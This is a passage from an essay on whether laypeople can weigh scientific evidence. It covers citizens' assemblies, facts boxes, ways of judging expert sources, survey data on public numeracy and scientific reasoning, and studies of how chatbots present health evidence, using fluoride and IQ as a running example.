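A citizens' assembly gives laypeople far more help than a table or a school course does. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the wider population, then give them several days to hear evidence, question specialists and agree on recommendations. A citizens' jury works the same way with fewer people. Supporters cite both as proof that ordinary people can handle technical questions given enough time.

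Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members spent six weekends in 2020 considering how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. They discussed transport, home heating, food and electricity, and voted on the options by secret ballot. Their September 2020 report gave detailed recommendations and the reasons for them.

The members had a lot of support. Four expert leads worked to make the information accurate and balanced. Some speakers explained the evidence, and others argued openly for a position. Facilitators ran the discussions at each table and made sure quiet members had a turn to speak. Parliament had already set the target, so the members did not have to judge whether it was right.

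How well an assembly weighs evidence is difficult to judge, because its questions have no known correct answers to check against. A recommendation about flying depends both on how much carbon planes emit and on what people think is fair, and a vote combines the two. Informed, orderly discussion is a good sign, but members could have such a discussion while accepting the experts' account of the facts and supplying the values themselves. That would be a sensible division of labour, and Hardwig would have little reason to object to it.

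### What carries over to a chatbot

An AI system can provide much of this support at almost no cost. It can convert percentages into natural frequencies, put benefits and harms side by side in a table, and explain why a small study deserves caution. Unlike a printed facts box, it can also answer as many follow-up questions as the user wants to ask. But it is a weaker substitute for an assembly's speakers, because opposing speakers can object to each other's descriptions of the evidence, while only the user can correct a chatbot that writes both sides.

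Whether people receive evidence in a usable form is a separate question. Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study*, tested this by asking three models that were freely available in 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large) about screening for breast and prostate cancer. Raters scored the answers on two checklists. MAPPinfo covers the quality of health information broadly, while ebmNucleus concentrates on what a person needs for a decision, such as numbers for benefits and harms, the quality of the evidence and the meaning of a positive result.

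The researchers first wrote the questions themselves, at three levels of knowledge. To find out how much screening helps, they asked about "the advantage" in the least informed version and for the absolute effect, meaning the change in the number of people affected, in the most informed. If screening cut deaths from five to four in every 1,000 people, the absolute effect would be one death fewer per 1,000, although an advertiser could also call it a 20% reduction. All three models gave better answers to more informed questions. But even with the best-informed questions, ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half of the maximum, and Mistral's model did only somewhat better.

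In the second study, 300 adults recruited to resemble the British population used one of the models to find out about screening. They could send up to four messages and sent three on average, with a median length of seven words. Without any guidance, they obtained answers that scored about 17% of the maximum on MAPPinfo and 13% on ebmNucleus. People with more education and more general experience of chatbots got better answers, but those who often used chatbots for health questions got worse ones.

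Half of the participants also saw a short reminder to ask about their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were to happen. The reminder moderately improved the answers on both checklists, by a similar amount for each model, but they stayed well below the standard. A single sentence of advice therefore helps, but less than the researchers' expert wording did. Someone who knows to ask for an absolute effect already has part of the knowledge she hoped to get from the system.

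The low scores overstate the problem in some respects. Participants were told to look for general information about screening, but 18 of the 27 points on ebmNucleus depended on details about a specific test. MAPPinfo gives credit for things like named authors and suitable graphics, which chatbots seldom provide. The models are old, and Rebitschek and colleagues accept that newer ones may do better. The study also did not measure what participants understood or decided after reading the answers.

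Developers could fix much of this by instructing models to give absolute effects and natural frequencies whenever someone asks about a test or treatment, so that users would not need to know the right words to ask for them. Rebitschek and colleagues suggest something similar but warn that full automation could make people less involved in their own decisions. That risk seems worth taking where the alternative is an answer without any numbers.

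### The weighing that comes before the table

In most of these successes, specialists had selected and weighed the evidence before any layperson saw it. Someone who solves the mammogram problem takes the 950 false positives as given. If the correct figure were 475, the probability of cancer after a positive test would be 80/555, or about 14%, and nothing in the problem would reveal the mistake. In Wiencke's article, Schwartz described the facts box as a way to summarise what the US Food and Drug Administration knows when it approves a drug. Brick and colleagues built their facts boxes from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical research, and for flu vaccination they replaced several ranges with single central estimates. One comprehension question asked how many of 100 children who took antibiotics had a ruptured eardrum, a figure given in the box.

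A box about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows how much of the evaluation can be done before a reader sees the evidence. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces the box. According to the box, the two main trials, analysed together, showed no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. It also gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding. A reader can understand this in a minute. If she had received the two trials separately, she would have had to decide whether to combine them and how far to trust each one, which someone had already done for her.

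Specialists still disagree about fluoride's effect on children's IQ, so anyone who made a facts box about it would have to choose a figure. The candidates run from about 7 points to no association, depending on which studies count. Readers would probably do well on a comprehension test about any of these figures, but whether a parent worried would depend on which one she saw. Including them all would be more honest, but it would put her back in the position of Goldman's novice. "Evaluative AI" designs, in which a system offers evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation, also depend on a prior choice about which studies to count.

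A sceptic can accept nearly all of these results, because laypeople who read a facts box learn what a treatment does and decide whether to take it, without having to judge how strongly the evidence supports the claim. The school trials come closest to testing the ability that sceptics say laypeople lack, since the students had to judge the basis of a claim themselves. The students improved, but few became good at it.

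The decision the box leaves to readers can still matter a great deal. People with insomnia who took the sleeping pill Lunesta fell asleep after 30 minutes on average, compared with 45 minutes for those who took a placebo, and they slept 37 minutes longer. Woloshin and Schwartz told WNYC that some people might think this worth taking a drug for and others might not. Readers can decide that for themselves without knowing any pharmacology. If they had been given only a recommendation, someone else would have made the choice for them. The parent with the fluoride question can make a comparable choice only after someone has established what fluoride does at 0.7 mg/L.

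## The case for judging sources instead of evidence

The sceptics and the designers of facts boxes disagree about whether laypeople can weigh evidence. A view between theirs is that laypeople seldom need to, because they can judge the people who have already weighed it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, accepts that most laypeople cannot judge most scientific claims directly, and that they mostly decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe. She argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can do this reliably. Such a person can use the five signs that Goldman lists, though each has its own difficulty.

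### How well each side argues

Goldman's first sign, which he calls dialectical superiority, is that one expert answers every point and the other answers none. He treats quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

Grundmann doubts that people should give much weight to how well someone performs in an argument, and describes a German dispute in which this misled people. Germany's society of lung specialists drew on some 400 papers to argue that nitrogen oxides harm elderly and ill people even below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, published a reply with 113 co-signers, most of them doctors. He argued that if small breaches of the limit were toxic, smokers would die within months, because they inhale far higher concentrations. When he debated an epidemiologist on a television talk show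 in January 2019, Köhler was quick and appealed to common sense, while the epidemiologist argued awkwardly and cited one study after another.

Both men were professors, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. But he ran a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxides, whereas his opponent had done such research and the overwhelming majority of scientists in the field agreed with him. Grundmann points out that viewers could have learned all this from Wikipedia in a few minutes.

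Anderson proposes a narrower test of whether someone responds to critics at all. In her example, a man who rejects evolution says there are no fossils of transitions between species. A palaeontologist lists a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. A layperson can see that he has not answered. However, the test misses people who answer their critics badly. If the man had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong but would still have passed, because his reply would have had the form of an answer.

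### How many experts agree

Counting experts seems safer than watching them argue, but Goldman gives the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers provide no more reason to accept the guru's view than the guru does alone. Goldman derives this from the same likelihood ratios that combined the four studies in the sceptic's example. When two experts accept a claim, the ratio for the pair is the first expert's ratio multiplied by

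P(second agrees, given that the first accepts the claim and it is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first accepts the claim and it is false).

Suppose the first expert accepts a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Her acceptance is four times as likely if the claim is true, so it should raise a novice's confidence in the claim from 50% to 80%. The value of a second expert's agreement depends on how he reached it.

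| How the second expert forms a view | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Ratio added | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Usually copies, without checking | 80% | 80% | 1 | 80% |
| Checks some of the first expert's reasoning | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Investigates separately and is equally reliable | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

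A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. If ten experts all repeat one leader, together they contribute a ratio of 4. Three who investigated separately contribute 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. When the three disagree with the ten, the odds favour the three by 64 to 4, or 16 to 1.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* (2007) that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. He argues that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He defends, with qualifications, siding with the majority of experts, though he grants that this is often a bad idea.

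A follower's opinion might count for something if he chose his guru carefully. Suppose a novice thinks it equally likely that the guru is right 90% of the time or only 50%. She should put the chance that he is right about a claim at 70%, the average of the two. If she then learns that a careful person compared several gurus and picked this one, she might become 80% sure that he is the more reliable kind, which would raise the chance that he is right to 82%. The follower has given her evidence about the guru's reliability, though no separate evidence about the claim. Goldman's calculation leaves this out because it treats the first expert's reliability as already known.

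Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people copy others' choices instead of using their own information. Once a cascade starts, further choices add little evidence, however many people make them. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective, and argues that both are valuable. Two teams that reach their conclusions separately but use the same data and methods would have only the first kind.

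Goldman expects scientists to criticise one another, so he thinks a novice can often reasonably assume that they form their views somewhat independently. He allows that when almost all of them agree, the novice can decide whom to trust by counting how many are on each side. He is much more doubtful about counting when scientists are split fairly evenly, because the novice usually knows too little about who has influenced whom.

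### Credentials and interests

Credentials are a form of agreement too, because an examiner who awards a degree certifies that the student has learned what the examiner takes to be true. Anderson ranks expertise in eight levels, from laypeople to leaders of the field. She places a scientist with a doctorate in another subject only two levels above a layperson. Credibility rises steeply at the sixth level, where people regularly publish research on the subject.

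Lay readers can use this ranking to see that some impressive lists of dissenters include few relevant experts. More than 31,000 people had signed a petition against the theory of global warming by 2008, but only 3,697 claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed a doctorate in climate science and found one active researcher among them. The ranking is less useful against a dissenter who ranks near the top. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who lent his name to doubts about climate change.

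People's politics also affect how they judge credentials. Anderson reports an experiment in which Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. The credentials were the same whether the author said global warming was a high risk or a low one. When the author said the risk was high, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When he said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

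A layperson can often find out who paid for a study. Goldman cites research on published reports about new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap could arise because companies fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Even so, if 95% of company-funded reports avoid an unfavourable conclusion, a reader learns little about the drug from one more such report.

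Judging sources by their interests is harder when all of them have something to gain. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to win funding, which an outsider would struggle to detect. Levy adds that climate sceptics accuse mainstream scientists of following grant money, just as the scientists accuse the sceptics of following oil money. He thinks the sceptics' accusation is wrong, but he also thinks a novice who is seriously unsure whom to trust could not establish this by comparing incentives.

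### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence for whether to trust them. A claim that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things evidently knows something that others do not, and a novice may reasonably extend some trust to the people that forecaster trains.

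Many experts never make predictions that outsiders can check. When they do, their success may not answer the question the outsider needs answered. In Levy's example, a mechanic replaces a driver's brake pads. If the new pads work, the driver knows that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

In *Track Records*, Huang finds a problem that remains even when everyone can see everyone's record. In her computer simulation, scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six values from 0 to 1. At each of 100 steps, every scientist tosses the coin once, revises her view with some error, and then combines that view with the average view of the scientists whose predictions have been best so far. Some scientists listen only to the top 5% and others to the top half, and they differ in how much weight they give to others' views.

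Huang compared this community with one whose members ranked each other but ignored each other's opinions. The scientists who listened to the best predictors ended up less accurate on average, and the most widely trusted among them were much less likely to be the accurate ones. Early on, some scientists have good records through luck, and their errors spread because many others listen to them. Everyone's views then converge, which makes the records nearly useless for telling people apart. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who believes 70% has an average squared error of 0.2100 per toss, and one who believes 72% has an error of 0.2104. It would take thousands of tosses to distinguish them.

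When the scientists waited until the 51st toss before listening to anyone, accuracy improved greatly. When half of them chose at random whom to listen to, it improved a little. The model is very simple. A similar one by Bruner and Holman, in which scientists learn more slowly whom to trust, gave a more encouraging result. Unlike laypeople, Huang's simulated scientists also do their own research. Her result is still indirectly relevant to laypeople, because they often trust the scientists other scientists admire, and that admiration may come from early luck.

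### Looking the source up

Anderson combines several of these signs into a procedure. A layperson should ask whether the speaker has the relevant expertise, whether he is honest, and whether he answers to other researchers, for instance by sharing data and submitting work for peer review. She should then look for a consensus in reviews of the literature, surveys of experts and statements from scientific academies. She should accept any consensus she finds, despite a few dissenters, and otherwise suspend judgement.

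To show that this is easy, Anderson tried it on climate change, using only the first few results of a web search and the pages they linked to. Wikipedia led her to a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. It also led her to a literature review that found no paper rejecting the theory. Her search shows that the information was accessible, but a philosopher who already knows what to look for is not a typical user. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who thought that most scientists believed global warming was occurring fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. Anderson blames misleading media, political segregation and the influence of people's values, and concludes that citizens have the ability but often lack the disposition to use it.

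Professional fact-checkers use a procedure similar to hers. Wineburg and McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, watched fact-checkers, historians and Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and were often taken in by its official-looking logo or domain name. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation behind the site, a practice researchers call lateral reading.

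Schools can teach lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues report a study of 499 high school students, some of whom had six 50-minute lessons in the method. Those who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources than students in matched classes without them, although the researchers did not assign the classes at random. A short prompt helps less. In *Lateral Reading and Monetary Incentives to Spot Disinformation about Science* (2022), Panizza and colleagues report two experiments with 5,387 people, some of whom saw a pop-up recommending fact-checkers' techniques. The pop-up made people use the techniques more, but it improved their accuracy only when they did not already know the source.

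Searching online can also mislead people. *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged news articles. Those who searched online to evaluate a false article became more likely to believe it. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality results. A new false story may have few reliable pages about it and many unreliable ones that repeat it. A searcher can then mistake repetition for independent confirmation, as in Goldman's example of counting a guru's followers.

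The two sets of findings are compatible. Lateral readers look up who runs a site, and others have usually written about an established organisation's reputation. But a search for the story itself may turn up only copies of it. Judging sources therefore requires the skill of knowing what to search for.

### Whether judging sources takes expertise too

Levy takes this worry much further. He agrees that the signs on Goldman's list distinguish reliable experts from unreliable ones, but argues that a novice cannot apply them well when she most needs them. To know whether a consensus is independent enough to count, she would have to know how scientists in that field normally rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy. A biologist, for example, can reasonably accept evolutionary theory on trust. The healthy amount differs between fields, and only people who know a field can judge it.

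He compares such a novice to a scientist who judges questions outside her own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Such scientists are usually unreliable despite their training, so people with no scientific training have even less reason to trust their own judgment. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, likewise argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

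Levy argues that people use signs such as credentials and funding to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust the people they employ. A climate sceptic may check these signs just as carefully, but because he starts by trusting less trustworthy institutions, he ends up trusting less trustworthy experts, and more diligence would not help him. Levy thinks societies should instead make the signs people already follow, such as a news source's prominence, better indicators of reliability.

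Even if much of this is true, the signs can still be useful to someone asking an AI system a question. Levy mainly disputes that they can prove, on neutral grounds, that one novice's trust is better placed than another's. A user who wants to know about fluoride doesn't need that proof. If she already trusts scientific journals and academies, extending that trust will usually lead her to better-supported answers, and Levy grants that a reminder to check credentials or funding sometimes helps. He also concedes in a footnote that judging between two answers may take less expertise than finding one.

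His hardest cases are long disputes in which one side works to look like experts. He suggests that any sign that was easy to apply would already have ended these disputes. Many questions about medicines, diets or household risks have no such organised opposition, and for these a quick check of who is speaking can rule out a lot.

Grundmann offers a starting point for the trust that Levy says people need. A layperson can accept working scientists as experts in a minimal sense because science, when it functions properly, selects for training, rewards criticism and leaves its debates open to competition. She can then follow the view most of them share. She should withdraw this trust if she learns that a field does not work this way, as in Soviet genetics under Lysenko. This is reasonable advice for someone with no strong view of science as an institution, but it gives someone who already distrusts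 science little reason to change her mind.

### When one system writes both sides

When an AI system writes the survey, performance in argument loses more of its value as evidence than Goldman's other four signs. Goldman describes relying on it as an inference to the best explanation. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, the simplest explanation may be that the first knows more. As an invented example, suppose the better-informed expert in a debate answers every objection 60% of the time, and the worse-informed one 30% of the time. Seeing an expert answer every objection then gives a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of her being the better-informed one.

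If a single AI system writes both cases, the reader doesn't see the experts argue with each other. One side may have the last word because the system presented it second, or because more people have written about it online. If neither the order nor the amount of online writing depends on which side knows more, the reader has learned nothing about the experts. Two AI systems could argue against each other, but their performance would mainly be evidence about the systems, not about the human specialists whose work they cite.

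Giving both sides equal space can also mislead readers. Anderson describes research on newspaper reports that "balance" climate scientists with dissenters. People who read such reports became less likely to believe that the planet was warming, apparently because they concluded that scientists had not reached a consensus. A survey of evidence that gives each side three paragraphs could have the same effect even if every sentence in it were true.

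A system could avoid both problems by reporting on the experts as well as their arguments. It could state how widely specialists accept each view, who funded the main studies and how independent reviewers rated their quality. Where researchers have argued in public, it could name who raised each objection, who replied and whether the critics answered the reply, so the reader could apply Anderson's test to real people.

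The user would still have to take this report on trust, but she could check more of it than of a statistical argument. Papers usually include a funding statement, and an academy's position is on its website. A second chatbot is a weaker check, since the two may agree only because they learned from much the same text.

### Judging the sources on fluoride

The parent who asks about fluoride and IQ would get a much shorter answer if the system surveyed sources. It could give her the federal reviewers' conclusions and add that specialists still disagree about 0.7 mg/L. She could then apply Anderson's rule, which lets her provisionally accept the reviewers' finding about high exposures but says she should suspend judgement about ordinary American tap water.

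Lay users would weigh the sources differently if they knew which ones were independent. The federal review, the later meta-analysis and the published reply to its critics all support the same view, but the same team had a part in all three and drew largely on the same studies. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. The Wisconsin and Ohio State studies come from different teams with different data, so each adds more, even though they support different conclusions.

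An expert's credentials may not cover the question at issue. A professor of dentistry may know a lot about how fluoride protects teeth without having studied children's IQ, much as Köhler knew about lungs but had done no research on nitrogen oxides. A useful survey would identify which of the people it quotes have worked on the question.

Knowing a source's interests helps the parent on one point. The National Toxicology Program belongs to the same federal department as the Public Health Service, which recommends fluoridation, yet the program reported a link between fluoride and lower IQ at higher exposures. A wish to defend the policy could hardly explain that finding. But someone suspicious of the program could answer that toxicologists gain attention by finding hazards, and the parent has no easy way to weigh one motive against the other.

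Ratings of study quality give her a judgement she could not make herself. The meta-analysis rated most of its studies as having a high risk of bias, even though this weakened its headline figure. She has to trust the raters, but she can take some reassurance from a rating that counts against their own result, even without knowing how to rate a study. She cannot learn from any of the five signs what fluoride does at 0.7 mg/L, because the specialists do not agree on it.

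## How much statistics and scientific method the public knows

When specialists disagree, signs of who is reliable may not settle the question, and a user then has only her own knowledge of numbers and research to rely on. Governments and researchers have tested this knowledge in the general public, mostly with questions that need no specialist background. The results indicate what typical readers know before a better presentation of the evidence or lessons help them.

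### Numeracy

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tested adults' literacy, numeracy and problem solving in 31 countries and economies for the 2023 round of its Survey of Adult Skills. On average across OECD countries, 18% of adults lacked even the most basic proficiency in any of the three, according to its *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive*. The share who struggle with numbers must be at least that high, because the 18% leaves out anyone who reads well but cannot calculate.

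The OECD's *Adult numeracy skills* describes six levels of proficiency, from below Level 1 to Level 5. According to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), people at Level 1 can do simple sums with money or whole numbers, understand decimals and find a single figure in a table or chart. People who struggle at the start of the test answer simpler questions, in which they pick the largest of four numbers, such as 78.1, 81.7, 8.71 and 7.91.

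The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* gives three fuller examples. In one, people decide which temperatures in a table are acceptable for a cold room that must stay between −20°C and −15°C. In another, they calculate a wall's area and use the information on a packet to work out how many kilograms of render will cover it. In the third, someone has typed at least one wrong value into an online calculator that works out how many rolls of wallpaper to buy, and people have to find and correct the mistake.

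A reader needs little more than Level 1 skills to get one figure from a drug facts box. The mammogram problem is harder, even with natural frequencies, because the reader has to see that the 80 women with cancer are among the 1,030 who tested positive, and then work out the fraction. Evidence in prose is harder still. The OECD kept the wording of its numeracy tasks short and simple so that weak readers could show their skill with numbers, but an AI system's answer may spread its numbers over several paragraphs.

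The wallpaper task most resembles checking an AI system's work. People can solve it without specialist knowledge because they have the information they need to find the wrong value. But a parent reading a survey of the fluoride evidence would have to open the studies themselves to check whether the system had copied a figure wrongly.

### Probability and control groups

For decades, the US National Science Board's regular report, *Science and Engineering Indicators*, included a short test of how well Americans understand research. The Board's *Correct answers to scientific process questions* (2020) gives the results up to 2018.

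The probability questions concerned a couple whose children each have a one in four chance of inheriting an illness. People had to say whether a first child with the illness means the next three will not have it, and whether every child faces the same risk. In 2018, 65% answered both correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

The question on experiments described two scientists who want to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure. One would give the drug to 1,000 patients, and the other would give it to 500 and withhold it from another 500. People had to choose the second design and explain that it provides a comparison, and 49% did so. Only 24% could explain in their own words what it means to study something scientifically. Coders accepted any answer that mentioned testing theories, running experiments or making systematic comparisons.

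Scores depended heavily on people's general verbal ability, as the National Science Board's *Correct answers to scientific process questions, by respondent characteristic* (2020) shows.

| Correct in 2018 | All adults | Lowest verbal scores (0–4) | Highest verbal scores (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 65% | 41% | 84% |
| Experiment with a control group | 49% | 25% | 68% |
| Meaning of a scientific study | 24% | 7% | 46% |

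Even among the most verbally able, about a third could not explain why a drug trial needs a control group. Fluent readers may therefore follow every sentence of a survey and still not know why the control group matters.

The 2024 edition of the *Indicators* uses multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center put to Americans in November 2020. One question describes a scientist whose patients all recover from ear infections after two weeks of ear drops. According to the National Science Foundation's *Public Familiarity with Science and Technology Research Processes*, 60% saw that a second group without drops would most improve the study. Half correctly identified a possible explanation for a slow computer as a hypothesis.

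The two tests used different questions and samples, so the gap between 49% and 60% proves little, but it fits the common experience that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. A survey of evidence can use this by stating when a study had no comparison group, so that the reader only has to recognise why that matters. Probably fewer people could notice the missing comparison group themselves if the system listed only the study's result.

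Knowing about control groups would only partly help the parent evaluate the fluoride studies. The studies do compare children with higher and lower exposure, but it is harder to tell whether the groups were otherwise alike. They would not be if, for example, the wells with more fluoride also had more arsenic.

People who understand research also trust researchers somewhat more. In the Pew data, 44% of those who answered the ear-drop question correctly had a great deal of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, compared with 32% of the others. This complicates the idea that people who cannot weigh evidence can rely on its sources instead, since they are somewhat less inclined to trust those sources.

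### The Scientific Reasoning Scale

The American questions cover only a few ideas. Drummond and Fischhoff's *Development and Validation of the Scientific Reasoning Scale* describes a test meant to measure more of the skills that non-scientists need to judge the quality of a finding. The test has 11 short problems, each followed by a statement to mark true or false. The topics include confounding (when something else explains a result), random assignment and the reliability of measurements.

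Caliciuri and Lanz quote one of the original problems in *Scientific reasoning scale in Italy*. A researcher pours Brand A coffee into a cup with white tape and Brand B into an identical cup with black tape. A lab assistant hands the cups to tasters while the researcher watches their faces. The problem's statement, that the assistant should not watch the cups being filled, is true because an assistant who knows which brand is in which cup could unintentionally influence the tasters.

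Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does “putting on your thinking cap” reduce myside bias*, gave the scale to three groups of American adults. The first group, 605 members of online survey panels, averaged 5.57 correct answers out of 11, and guessing every answer would average 5.5. The other two groups came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and averaged 6.99 and 6.46. If people guessed whenever they did not know, those in the group that averaged 6.99 knew roughly three of the 11 answers on average.

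Despite the first group's average, not everyone in it was guessing. If they had been, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 1.7, but it was 2.45. Some people therefore did much better than chance, and others did worse than chance, probably because a wrong answer seemed right to them. Over a third of the group had at least a bachelor's degree.

Italians did better on an adapted version, in which people chose between two separate answers instead of marking a statement true or false. Caliciuri and Lanz gave it to 897 adults recruited to match the Italian population aged 18 to 60 by age, sex and region. They averaged 7.71 out of 11. On the coffee problem, 69% were right. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed, about 39% knew it, since half of the other 61% would have been right by luck. On the hardest problem, which was about causality, 58% were right, so on the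 same assumption only about 16% knew the answer.

The format differed, so the results cannot show that Italians reason better than Americans. But in both countries, many adults could not reliably apply ideas that a reader needs to criticise a study without help.

### The reading level of chatbots' answers

An AI system can explain these ideas in simple words, but the chatbots in a recent audit often did not. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok 50 health questions each, covering cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that every chatbot's answers were "difficult" to read on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, at about the level of a college text. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, notes that this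 is above the level experts recommend for public health information.

The Flesch score depends only on the length of sentences and words:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Higher Flesch reading ease scores mean easier text. Plain English scores between about 60 and 70, and difficult text between 30 and 50. Text with 20-word sentences scores 64 if its words average 1.45 syllables and 34 if they average 1.8. Medical terms quickly raise the average syllable count, so a system could often raise a text's score by replacing "cardiovascular events" with "heart attacks and strokes".

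Text with a good readability score can still involve difficult reasoning. "The lab assistant should not watch the cups being filled" has ten words and 13 syllables, which gives it a score of about 87. Most children could read it, yet three in ten Italian adults got the taste-test problem wrong. Simpler language would help people who find the vocabulary hard, but it would do less for people who don't know why a taste test should be blind.

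Two experts also rated the chatbots' answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6% were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The raters looked for false balance, where a chatbot presents scientific and unscientific claims as if they had similar support. They considered it along with accuracy and completeness, so the overall figure does not show how common false balance was.

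Open-ended questions, which usually called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Closed questions often had one correct answer in line with the scientific consensus. Surveys of evidence may have similar problems because they also contain many separate claims, though a list of treatments differs from an account of the evidence for each. Readers would have had trouble checking the answers because no chatbot gave a fully accurate list of references.

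The results probably make today's chatbots look worse than they are. Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and the developers have replaced the models of early 2025 several times since. More accurate answers aren't necessarily easier to read, since they can still contain long sentences full of technical words.

### General claims and who they cover

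Some sentences are easy to read but leave out how widely a finding applies. "People benefit from a Mediterranean diet" might mean some people, most people or everyone. Linguists call such a statement a generic, a general claim in the present tense without a word such as "some" or "most". Scientists often write this way, even about small studies of unusual groups.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how different readers interpret generic claims. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each had a generic version, a past-tense version, and a version with "might" or "the study suggests". They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees to rate on five-point scales how widely each claim applied and how credible it was. They also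 collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Specialists in the two subjects gave the generic claims lower ratings than laypeople did, while both AI models gave them higher ones.

| Difference from laypeople's ratings of generic claims | How widely the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
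| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

These ratings have no correct answers, and some of the 18 findings surely apply very widely. Still, a scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may expect readers to infer limits on that claim that many of them will not think of. Most of the lay participants had undergraduate degrees, so the study is weaker evidence about people with little education.

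A postgraduate degree in another subject did not seem to help much. Engineers, natural scientists and humanities scholars did not differ significantly from laypeople in how widely they applied the generic claims. Those groups were small, but the result supports Collins and colleagues' argument that specialists know things about their own field that are not in its texts.

Across all groups, people rated past-tense claims 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and very slightly higher for credibility. An author can therefore write "statins reduced the risk in this trial" without losing trust. People found claims with "might" or "suggests" somewhat less credible, and many participants thought "might" was too vague to be useful.

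An AI summary can remove such limits before the reader sees them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that language models often replaced qualified claims with unqualified general ones when they summarised scientific texts. For example, a system could turn the federal reviewers' conclusion about fluoride exposures above 1.5 mg/L into "fluoride lowers children's IQ". That sentence omits the dose and presents an association as a cause. A parent who read only the summary could not recover either limit.

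Not all newer models have this preference. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the human participants. Its stated objection was that hedging can "make it harder for non-expert audiences to interpret the practical meaning". DeepSeek-V3.1, like most of the humans, usually chose "this study suggests". It is unclear whether current systems still overstate findings in their summaries, because choosing among four wordings is a different task from writing a summary, and OpenAI and DeepSeek have both released later models. A user can ask for details that a summary leaves out, such as who took part and what dose they received.

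### Low scores and particular questions

Some wrong answers on these tests come from the wording, so the scores don't show that half the public cannot judge a study. People interviewed by the Italian team found the true-or-false statements confusing, which is one reason for the new format. The American score on experiments fell from 51% in 2010 to 34% in 2012 and then rose to 53% in 2014, but Americans' understanding of control groups is unlikely to have changed that much in four years. The National Science Foundation's *Science and Technology* notes that the 2012 fall came entirely from the part where people explained their choice in their own words. The share who chose the right design stayed stable.

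People may also know what scientists think but disagree. Science News Explores' *U.S. grasp of science is improving* describes an experiment in which three quarters of people asked whether elephants evolved from earlier species answered correctly, but only half did when the question was about humans.

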